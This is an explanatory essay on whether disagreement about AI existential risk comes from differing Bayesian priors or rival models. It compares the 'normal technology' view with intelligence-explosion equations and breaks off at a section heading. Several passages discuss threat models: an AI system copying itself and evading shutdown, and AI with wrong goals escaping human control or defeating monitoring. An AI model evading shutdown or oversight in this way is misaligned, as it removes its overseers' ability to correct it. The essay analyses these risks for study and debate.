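# Is disagreement about AI risk a matter of priors or of rival hypothesis spaces?

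## Bayes' rule and what it assumes the two sides share

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) give very different estimates of their size, even after reading the same material and discussing it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, had 22 people spend eight weeks reading about and discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the end, the median probability estimate was 20% in the group worried about AI and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with strong track records.

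One explanation of the disagreement comes from Bayesian probability theory, which treats beliefs as probabilities and gives a rule for revising them when evidence arrives. On this account, the two sides are weighing the same possibilities, but they started with different probabilities or disagree about how strong the evidence is. A rival explanation is that they have different models of how AI affects the world. Some people expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. Others expect AI systems to take over the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress keeps accelerating. If these models are different enough, the two sides may not agree on how probable a piece of news was under each model, and the Bayesian calculation requires that agreement.

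### The rule in odds form

A hypothesis is a claim, such as "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100". A person's hypothesis space is the full set of possibilities to which they assign probability. The prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before taking a given piece of evidence into account, so last year's conclusion can serve as this year's prior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under another.

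Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. In its simplest form, Bayes' rule is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, because working it out means averaging over every possibility there is. But the same equation holds for not-H, and dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E). What remains is a statement about odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25):

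posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here "posterior" means "after the evidence", and the likelihood ratio is P(E given H) divided by P(E given not-H). The evidence affects the calculation only through that ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates Bayes' rule with a blood test for HIV. The test comes back positive for 99% of people who have the virus and 5% of people who do not, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 19.8. If the patient comes from a group in which 10% are infected, a positive result raises the probability of infection to 69%. If only 0.1% of the group are infected, the same result raises it to just 2%. Two doctors who disagreed about which group the patient belonged to would therefore reach very different conclusions, even though both had read the test correctly.

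### Splitting a disagreement into two parts

Now take two people, Anna and Ben, who see the same evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so for each of them the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. Subtract Ben's equation from Anna's:

gap in log posterior odds = gap in log prior odds + gap in log likelihood ratios

In the standard Bayesian analysis, part of Anna and Ben's final disagreement existed before the evidence came in, and the rest comes from how they read the evidence.

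Logarithms also give the gap a convenient unit, the deciban. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. Alan Turing used this arithmetic for codebreaking in 1940 and 1941, measuring the weight of evidence in decibans, as his wartime assistant Good recounts in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979). Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can detect.

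Suppose Ben starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and Anna with 25%. A testing organisation then finds that an AI system can copy itself to new computers and evade attempts to shut it down. Both think the chance of this finding was 40% if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and 10% if it is not, so they share a likelihood ratio of 4. (All figures for Anna and Ben are illustrative.) Ben's odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of 3.9%, and Anna's rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57%. The last row of the table assumes five such findings, independent of one another under either hypothesis.

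| | Ben | Anna | Anna's odds divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1% | 25% | 33 |
| After one finding | 3.9% | 57% | 33 |
| After five findings | 91% | 99.7% | 33 |

Anna and Ben both move in the same direction at every step, and the ratio between their odds stays at 33, or about 15 decibans. But the gap between their probabilities grows from 24 percentage points to 53 after the first finding, then shrinks to under 9. An observer who tracked only the percentages would report that they had polarised and then converged, although both gave each finding the same weight.

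The last row also shows why Bayesians tend not to worry much about priors. If everyone shares the same likelihood ratio, enough evidence brings them close to the same probability, provided nobody began at zero. Any remaining disagreement must then come from the priors, and it should matter less as evidence accumulates.

The two groups of 2023 ended with median odds of 0.25 and 0.0012, which differ by a factor of about 208, or 23 decibans. If we treat each median as a single person's view, these final odds fit several histories equally well. The groups could have started with odds 208 times apart and read all the evidence alike. They could have started with the same odds and differed by a factor of 208 in how strongly they weighed the evidence. They could also have started ten times apart and differed by a factor of 21 in how they weighed it.

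### What the split takes for granted

Subtracting one equation from the other makes sense only if H and E mean the same thing in both and each likelihood is a definite number. The HIV case meets these conditions automatically, but an argument about the next 75 years may not.

Anna and Ben may well agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Agreeing on not-H is harder, because "no catastrophe" is a composite hypothesis that covers several more specific models, such as AI progress stalling or AI becoming very powerful but remaining under human control. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2020) describes reasoners who face a world too complex to handle whole, so each divides the possibilities differently to form a simpler, incomplete model. Unless the differences between their models are trivial, talking to one another will often fail to bring them to common beliefs. It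 does bring them to similar beliefs if the models have enough in common, even when each also has its oddities. In this setting, a common refinement, meaning a finer set of hypotheses in which both sides' hypotheses can be expressed, exists by construction, but the reasoners are not using it.

The two sides also need the same description of the evidence, and on the whole they seem to have one. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed the arguments about AI risk that guests made on a long-running interview podcast, and found that opposing sides rarely disagree about current facts. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, say that they and their opponents disagree even about things anyone can observe now, such as how fast people are adopting AI. In such cases, the two sides have no single E to update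 on.

The demand for definite likelihoods is the most troublesome of the three. The HIV test has measured error rates, so anyone who knows them must accept the same likelihoods. Nobody has measured how often AI systems evade shutdown in worlds where AI stays under control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a science whose practitioners disagree widely about likelihoods, so that one scientist takes a theory to make some result very probable and a colleague takes the same theory to make it very improbable. The entry concludes that the two scientists are using the same sentence for empirically different theories.

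In the split, the gap in log likelihood ratios was supposed to measure how differently two people read the evidence about one shared hypothesis. If the entry is right, a very large gap is a sign that they do not share the hypothesis. The entry allows for small differences, which are harmless because the rule still works with a range of values in place of an exact number. But *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) describes a result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz about people who watch an endless series of signals without being sure how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. Even when that uncertainty is vanishingly small, it can leave them in substantial disagreement in the limit. So the reassuring last row of the table depends on both people knowing the likelihood ratio as well as sharing it.

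### Four ways the split can fail

Suppose first that Anna and Ben agree about every specific model and differ only in how much weight they give each model within a composite hypothesis. Both now start with a 10% probability of catastrophe. They agree that the shutdown finding has a 40% chance if catastrophe is coming, a 10% chance if AI progress stalls, and a 60% chance if AI becomes powerful and stays under control, because in that last world people look hard for such behaviour and fix it in time. The finding's likelihood under "no catastrophe" is the average of the last two figures, weighted by how probable each person thinks the two models are. Ben puts 80% of the no-catastrophe weight on a stall, so he gets a likelihood of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 2. Anna puts 80% of it on successful control, so she gets 50% and a ratio of 0.8. The same finding therefore raises Ben's probability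 of catastrophe from 10% to 18% and lowers Anna's to 8%.

Anna and Ben have moved in opposite directions, but the standard analysis applies again once we list three hypotheses instead of two. They then share every likelihood and differ only in their priors over the three. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a more general model by Freeborn that supports the same conclusion. People in the model agree about which beliefs depend on which and how reliable the evidence is, but the same piece of evidence can still move their views further apart because their background beliefs differ. Opposite reactions to the same news are therefore poor evidence that two people have different hypothesis spaces.

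Ben may understand what an intelligence explosion would be (AI improving AI until it far exceeds human ability) and still give it a probability of exactly zero. Any likelihood ratio times zero is zero, so no finding can raise that probability, and because zero has no logarithm, the split gives no figure for the gap between him and Anna. Even so, the two can discuss what they would expect to see if an explosion were under way.

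Ben may also never have thought of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that doctors have not identified every disease a patient might have. Ben can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", but it makes no definite prediction, so he can almost never calculate its likelihood. He can then use evidence to rank the hypotheses on his list, but not to show that the best of them is probable, because an unlisted one might do better. Anna can often fix this by describing the missing hypothesis to Ben, but Bayes' rule has no step for adding it, because the rule only moves probability among hypotheses he already has.

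The hardest case is a hypothesis that one side cannot state in its own terms. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Someone who thinks it is impossible can give it a probability of zero, but someone who thinks it is incoherent has no claim to which they could assign a probability, even zero. A careful definition will resolve some of these cases, but it is hard to know in advance which.

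These are different failures, and the word "incommensurable", which means lacking a common measure, fits only some of them. It fits when a hypothesis is hard to translate into the other side's vocabulary. It may also fit when someone has not considered a hypothesis, if understanding it takes concepts they do not yet have. It does not fit when people weight the same models differently, or when someone understands a hypothesis and assigns it zero probability.

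## The two worldviews written out as models

To tell whether the two sides disagree about numbers in a shared model or about the model itself, we need to know each view's variables, the causal links between them, and the figures its proponents have put on them. Narayanan and Kapoor have described the causal links but given few figures. On the other side, economists and forecasters have written down an equation and tried to estimate its terms.

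### AI as normal technology

The normal technology thesis comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. In their newsletter of the same name, they later summarized the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain separates gains in AI capability from their effects on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it.

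Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, splits the chain into four stages with speed limits at each.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | The gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably |
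| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind the rival scenario AI 2027, quotes much of the essay's evidence for these limits. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade despite well-known weaknesses. As for products, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

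Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a product is good for. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Institutions are harder to predict than users because changing them often takes collective action. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

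The chain also has an arrow from adoption back to innovation. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars improved this way. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives made the cars better still. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

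Suppose, for illustration, that a new capability takes two years to develop, three to turn into a reliable product, five to win users and fifteen for institutions to absorb. The whole process takes 25 years, and it would still take 23 if AI made the first stage instantaneous. Narayanan and Kapoor claim something very like this when they write that their argument applies even if AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". Their forecast of slow change therefore depends on the main limits lying outside the AI system, where the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. It does not require AI capabilities to stall. They say that many of the limits are external and also that they should be, so the thesis is partly a recommendation.

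Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match what people want, and control means keeping it within bounds whatever its goals are. They think control without alignment is possible and does not look particularly hard. Auditors can test a system before and during its use, and operators can monitor it and step in when it misbehaves. To counter phishing, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email filters and browser protections instead of trying to build a model that cannot write a deceptive email. They discuss accidents, misuse, arms races and misalignment, and regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of these risks. They also expect AI to bring the kinds of harm that earlier technologies brought, such as inequality, and fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse.

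### The intelligence explosion as an equation

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. His argument, quoted in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design better ones still.

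The current version can start before any machine surpasses everyone at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop: as AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The question is whether each cycle is quicker than the last.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* approaches this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for the capability of AI software, or more exactly its efficiency, and R for research effort:

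growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the pace of discovery. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the field advances.

If a fixed number of humans do the research, R stays the same while A^(−β) shrinks, so growth slows down. Now let AI do all the research. The research effort is then the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of it, which is A. Replacing R with C × A gives:

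growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, A is the only variable on the right-hand side that changes. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, ten doublings of A would make growth four times as fast. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the work. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, the same ten doublings would make growth a quarter as fast. If the two are equal, growth is steady and exponential. Researchers usually write the condition for growth to speed up as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β. The value of r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

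Taken literally, the equation sends A to infinity by some finite date if r is above 1. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The usual view is that growth would level off at some limit, but that the equation might fit well across many orders of magnitude before then. Ord also shows that the infinity comes partly from the choice of formula. Under other formulas, A grows faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. To reach infinity by a finite date, the time taken by each round of the loop has to shrink rapidly towards zero.

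Ord also points out a more basic gap, which is that the equation does not describe AI becoming more intelligent. A measures how much research labour a given amount of computing power supplies, so the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour.

### Is λ larger than β?

Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers log every test they run. The data gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly but not clearly below the threshold of 1. In four other areas of software, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. For the US economy as a whole, r was only about 0.25 to 0.32. Software therefore looks unusually favourable to an explosion, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether its r exceeds 1.

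Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden adapted the equation for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine an AI company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, which they estimate at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

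Davidson and Houlden reach their median of 1.2 through several judgements, starting from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse over time. Each adjustment is larger than the 0.2 gap between their median and the threshold.

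Experiments also enter their equation directly, because researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to think of them. The equation therefore multiplies λ by the share of software progress that comes from thinking, which they put at 0.5. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, the condition for acceleration is only just met (0.3 against 0.25), and each doubling of software takes about 3.4% less time than the one before. At that rate, another eightfold speedup would take 60 doublings, and in Forethought's model r falls as software approaches its limits. So on the median figures, most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Across the full range of inputs, the simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years will.

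AI 2027 is a more aggressive forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published it two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Its research supplement estimates a fivefold speed-up from AI that codes as well as the best humans, and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that surpasses the best human researchers. By a rough calculation, Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 team's median scenario.

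All these estimates use the standard equation, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and proposes a model that splits AI progress into two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks.

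Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both need to be above 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training, either of which could prevent an explosion, so 49% may be too high.

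Two people who accepted Tadepalli's model could still disagree about whether an explosion is coming, but it would be an ordinary Bayesian disagreement about numbers. They would also know to measure how fast efficiency is improving, because learning that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

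### From fast research to a changed world

None of these equations represents hospitals or regulators. The explosion view needs a second set of causal links to get from a fast-improving AI system to a transformed society, and the AI Futures Project supplies them. It thinks the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. In its scenario, the users who matter most are the AI companies, followed by governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold up their research. The AI Futures Project expects these companies, once they have superintelligence, to use it on the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

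The AI Futures Project values control as an early measure that buys time, but expects it to fail against AI far more capable than its overseers. Ord adds reasons why the loop itself would be dangerous. It could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond, and one AI system with the wrong goals could corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between systems would also give society less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones.

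| | Normal technology | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| What drives change | People and organisations putting AI to use | AI doing the research that produces better AI |
| What limits it | Reliability, learning, safety rules, institutions | Harder ideas, computing power, the ultimate limits of software |
| What counts as danger | Accidents, misuse, arms races, inequality | AI with the wrong goals escaping human control |
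| Effect of much faster AI research | Small, because later stages set the pace | Large, because the gains feed back into research |
| Variables central to this model only | Hours of real use, learning curves, institutional change | λ, β, the initial speed-up, the distance to software's limits |

The last row slightly exaggerates the separation. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the speed of research, and the AI 2027 team discusses adoption, but each side treats the other's main variable as secondary.

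### Hypotheses that both sides can state

Although the two models use different variables, both sides can understand two questions. The first is whether AI research will become self-accelerating. The second is whether limits outside AI, such as institutions and the need for real-world testing, will make social change take decades. Answering yes or no to each gives four possibilities.

| | Outside limits hold | Outside limits give way |
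|---|---|---|
| Research does not accelerate itself | AI as normal technology | Fast social change without an explosion |
| Research accelerates itself | Still normal technology, according to Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 |

The four cells are a common refinement of the two views. The normal technology thesis covers the whole left-hand column, because Narayanan and Kapoor say it would hold even if AI became self-improving. AI 2027 occupies one cell. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a conditional probability, the probability that the outside limits hold if AI research accelerates itself. The AI 2027 team expects superintelligent AI to remove these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to hold, although they say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. So they also accept some causal link between self-improvement and the failure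 of their thesis, but they think it is weaker than the AI 2027 team does.

Writing the worldviews out as models also narrows two other disputes. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar controls might work indefinitely if AI stays weak and has little capacity to act on its own, so the dispute about control is largely about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a gradual increase in automated research instead of a single moment of take-off, but the AI 2027 team replies that its own model has no sudden jumps either, though its curve is very steep.

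The four cells do not cover everything in dispute. "Superintelligence arrives by 2030" does not fit, because the two sides disagree about what "superintelligence" means. Dates are a problem too. The AI 2027 team says it has not been able to get a timeline with probabilities from Narayanan and Kapoor, and had to guess from their comparison with the industrial revolution that they meant 50 to 100 years. Without a rough distribution over dates, nobody can calculate how probable a given event in, say, 2035 is under the normal technology thesis.

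### How the disputants explain their disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor think the two sides hold "very different causal understandings" of how technology affects society, and that if they themselves are wrong, they are probably wrong wholesale. They decline the other side's requests to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they consider such scenario forecasting meaningful only within the rival worldview. They also say that Scott Alexander's reply for the AI 2027 team mostly talks past them. Unlike them, Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the main issue.

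A Bayesian can still represent an expectation of being wrong wholesale. It means that the claims in a worldview tend to be true or false together, so a person puts most of their probability on a few complete worldviews and little on mixtures of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to forecast 2045 is harder to accommodate, since the calculation needs the predictions they consider pointless.

The AI 2027 team also describes its biggest disagreement as "paradigmatic", but the dispute looks, at least in part, like one about parameters. The team goes on to forecast that within two to ten years, AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to make their opponents' calculations irrelevant. A sceptic could assign that forecast a probability. The team treats the essay's speed limits in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's slow learning from real-world experience as a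 barrier, while the AI 2027 team treats the rate of learning as a number to enter into its models and expects it to improve.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, attributes part of the disagreement to priors. He is writing about people who expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, quickly surpass the most capable humans and transform the world very soon afterwards. One reason to doubt them, which Williams calls default scepticism, is that they predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially gives the prediction a 1% probability needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds.

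A low prior is only one of the reasons Williams reviews, and it must itself be based on something. If it is based on the record of past technologies, it already assumes that AI belongs with them, which is what the normal technology thesis asserts. The AI 2027 team makes a related point with a March 2020 column by the economist Tyler Cowen, which contrasted "base-raters", who doubted the worst predictions about COVID-19 because the world seldom changes quickly, with "growthers", who extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan. The two groups started with different probabilities because they had different ideas about which facts mattered. Default scepticism about AI may work the same way, in which case the prior is partly a product of the model.

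Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt the other side's further claims. Williams thinks even the strongest sceptical arguments are inconclusive and show at most that the other side is wrong about speed and scale, so it could still be right about the direction.

### Positions in between

Many researchers belong to neither camp. Forethought describes its own forecast as an intermediate view, between people who dismiss an intelligence explosion and people who expect an extremely rapid and sustained one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include the rest of the economy in their model, where advances in one research field help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just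 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Their conclusion is more dramatic than Forethought's, but their model includes effects of the wider economy that the basic research equation leaves out.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) keep both possibilities open. They treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence and describe the frictions that might slow each one. They expect growth driven by self-improvement to flatten eventually into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when. They also name "normal technology" as a possible outcome.

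They also describe how upheaval could come without an intelligence explosion. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold every year, which they consider conservative, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Existing AI abilities would become a cheap commodity even if the most advanced systems stopped improving. That would be a reason to assign considerable probability to the top right-hand cell of the table, where society changes quickly even though research never accelerates itself.

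Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews to find a middle ground risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and suggest that their own view may already be the moderate position some readers are looking for. But they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, and that it is coherent to accept one without the other. So someone could agree that AI will spread slowly through the economy and still doubt that monitoring will be enough to control it.

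## How a model's inner assumptions set its likelihoods

In the shutdown example, Anna and Ben agreed about every specific model but interpreted the finding differently because they divided the probability of "no catastrophe" differently among those models. "No intelligence explosion" is also a composite hypothesis, since research might hit a bottleneck soon after AI begins contributing, or AI might speed it up greatly before something else limits it.

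### Averaging over the models inside a hypothesis

Loredo and Wolpert (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, a tutorial written mainly for astronomers, illustrate composite hypotheses with a die. "The number on top is prime" is true if the die shows 2, 3 or 5, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those three faces. The same rule, the law of total probability, gives the likelihood of a composite hypothesis. If m stands for any of the specific models that H covers:

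P(E given H) = Σ P(E given m) × P(m given H)

The symbol Σ means "add up over every m", so this is the weighted average from the shutdown example, written for any number of models. Loredo and Wolpert quote the statistician Joseph Blitzstein, who would have called the rule "wishful thinking". You ask what you wish you knew, work out the answer for each possibility, and then average the answers.

Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles although computing power is growing no faster than before. Anna and Ben agree that this had a 50% chance if an intelligence explosion is coming. They also agree about two models without an explosion. In the early-bottleneck model, ideas get harder to find so quickly that AI barely raises the pace of research, and a doubling had a 2% chance. In the late-bottleneck model, AI gives research a large one-off boost before progress levels off, and a doubling had a 40%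 chance. Anna and Ben differ only in how they divide "no explosion" between these two models. (The figures are again illustrative.)

| | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on an early bottleneck, if no explosion | 80% | 10% |
| Weight on a late bottleneck, if no explosion | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood of the doubling, if no explosion | 0.096 | 0.362 |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of an explosion | 5.2 | 1.4 |
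| Probability of an explosion before the news | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of an explosion after the news | 37% | 13% |

Ben would call the doubling fairly strong evidence of an explosion, and Anna would call it weak. As in the shutdown example, this apparent disagreement about likelihoods is a disagreement about priors, here over when a bottleneck would arrive if there is no explosion. Ben gives an early bottleneck 72% and a late one 18%, while Anna gives them 9% and 81%. Ben, who was more confident that research would stall, also moves further towards expecting an explosion, because the doubling is strong evidence against an early bottleneck, the kind of non-explosion he thought most likely.

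The example shows why a large gap in likelihoods does not by itself prove that two people mean different things by a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers a difference in meaning from such a gap only if both people have stated all their background and auxiliary assumptions. Anna and Ben had not done so until they wrote down their weights.

A difference in weights also tends to shrink as evidence comes in. After the first doubling, Ben's weight on an early bottleneck drops from 80% to 17%. If the pace then doubles again, and the second doubling was as likely under each model as the first, his likelihood ratio for it is 1.5 and Anna's is 1.3. They now mostly agree on how to read such news, although they still disagree about how probable an explosion is.

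Changing the weights can only move Ben's ratio between 1.25 and 25. It would be 1.25 if he put all his weight on a late bottleneck and 25 if he put it all on an early one. Anyone who says that the doubling is no evidence of an explosion, which means a ratio of 1, must therefore reject one of the three shared likelihoods or have another model in mind.

Both ends of that range are easy to reach by mistake. Ben might treat the model he finds most plausible as if it were all of "no explosion", and get 25. Someone defending the no-explosion view after the event might pick whichever model fits the news best, say that the view had allowed for a doubling all along, and get 1.25. Loredo and Wolpert describe a popular method in astronomy and physics that resembles the second mistake. It sets uncertain background quantities to their best-fitting values, whereas a Bayesian would average over them.

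### A missing arrow

Some disagreements remain no matter how the weights change. They are easiest to see in a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend directly on which. Each node has a table of its probabilities given each combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

Ben's network has an arrow from research to the outcome "AI transforms society within ten years". He gives this outcome an 80% chance if there is an explosion and a 10% chance if there is not. His overall probability for it is 17% before the doubling and 36% afterwards.

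A third person, Clara, accepts all of Ben's figures about research, so her probability of an explosion also rises from 10% to 37%. But she thinks that institutions set the pace of social change however fast research goes, so her network has no arrow from research to social change. For her, the doubling is as probable with a transformation as without one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her probability of a transformation stays at 10%. The ratio would still be 1 if she used Anna's weights instead of Ben's, or if the pace of research doubled five more times.

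Clara has updated as much as Ben has, but on a variable that she considers irrelevant to the outcome, so an observer who asked only about the transformation might conclude that she was ignoring the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to her position, but they concede that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, so their network seems to have a weak arrow where Clara's has none.

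### How one report can move people in opposite directions

In the doubling example, Anna and Ben both become more confident of an explosion because the explosion model gives the news a higher probability than either bottleneck model does. With models like these, their confidence can move in opposite directions only if the likelihood under the main hypothesis falls between the likelihoods under its rivals, as it did for the shutdown finding.

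Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, work out which small networks allow the same evidence to move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. They assume that the two people agree on the variables, the arrows and the tables, and differ only in their priors for the root nodes, which have no arrows leading into them. If every path from a root node to the evidence runs through the hypothesis, both people must agree on whether the evidence supports the hypothesis or counts against it. If some path bypasses the hypothesis, their background beliefs can affect what the evidence means, so one person can become more confident and the other less.

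Their simplest case is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he becomes less confident. They agree about the position and about what good chess looks like, but differ on one background fact, which color Smith is playing.

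Jern and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and each group became more convinced of its original view. Many psychologists had regarded this as irrational. In the reconstruction, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% confident that most experts think otherwise. Bob's beliefs are the reverse. Both assume that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the expert consensus is correct, but only half the time if it is wrong, because researchers' bias then interferes. After the two conflicting studies, Alice's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 12%. This happens because conflicting results are more likely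 when the experts are wrong, and Alice and Bob each think the experts probably disagree with them.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 experiment cannot rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the people in it reasoned this way. The effect also does not need carefully chosen numbers. When the researchers filled in the tables of such networks at random, the two simulated people moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the network and on how the researchers drew the numbers.

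They also showed 417 online participants a chart of how common four fictional diseases were, grouped into two classes, and then two contradictory test results for a patient. In one condition, the first result pointed to a common disease and the second to a rare one in the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the second result as a probable error and become more certain of the first class. Among participants reminded that the two tests could not both be right, 43% did become more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results named only the classes. Without the reminder, the most common reaction was to become less certain. Background beliefs changed reactions in the predicted direction, but many participants did not follow the Bayesian rule.

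This kind of model also cannot use background beliefs to justify predictable polarisation. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, your present opinion must equal your best estimate of what you will rationally think later. Alice fits this rule. Before reading anything, she gives a 40% chance to a conflicting pair of studies, which would take her to 88%. The other possible results would leave her at 75% on average, so her expected future opinion is the 80% she already holds. But if someone can predict that another year of AI news will make them more worried, whatever the news is, they should be more worried now. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can still be rational, and so rejects the standard assumptions.

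### Trust in the source

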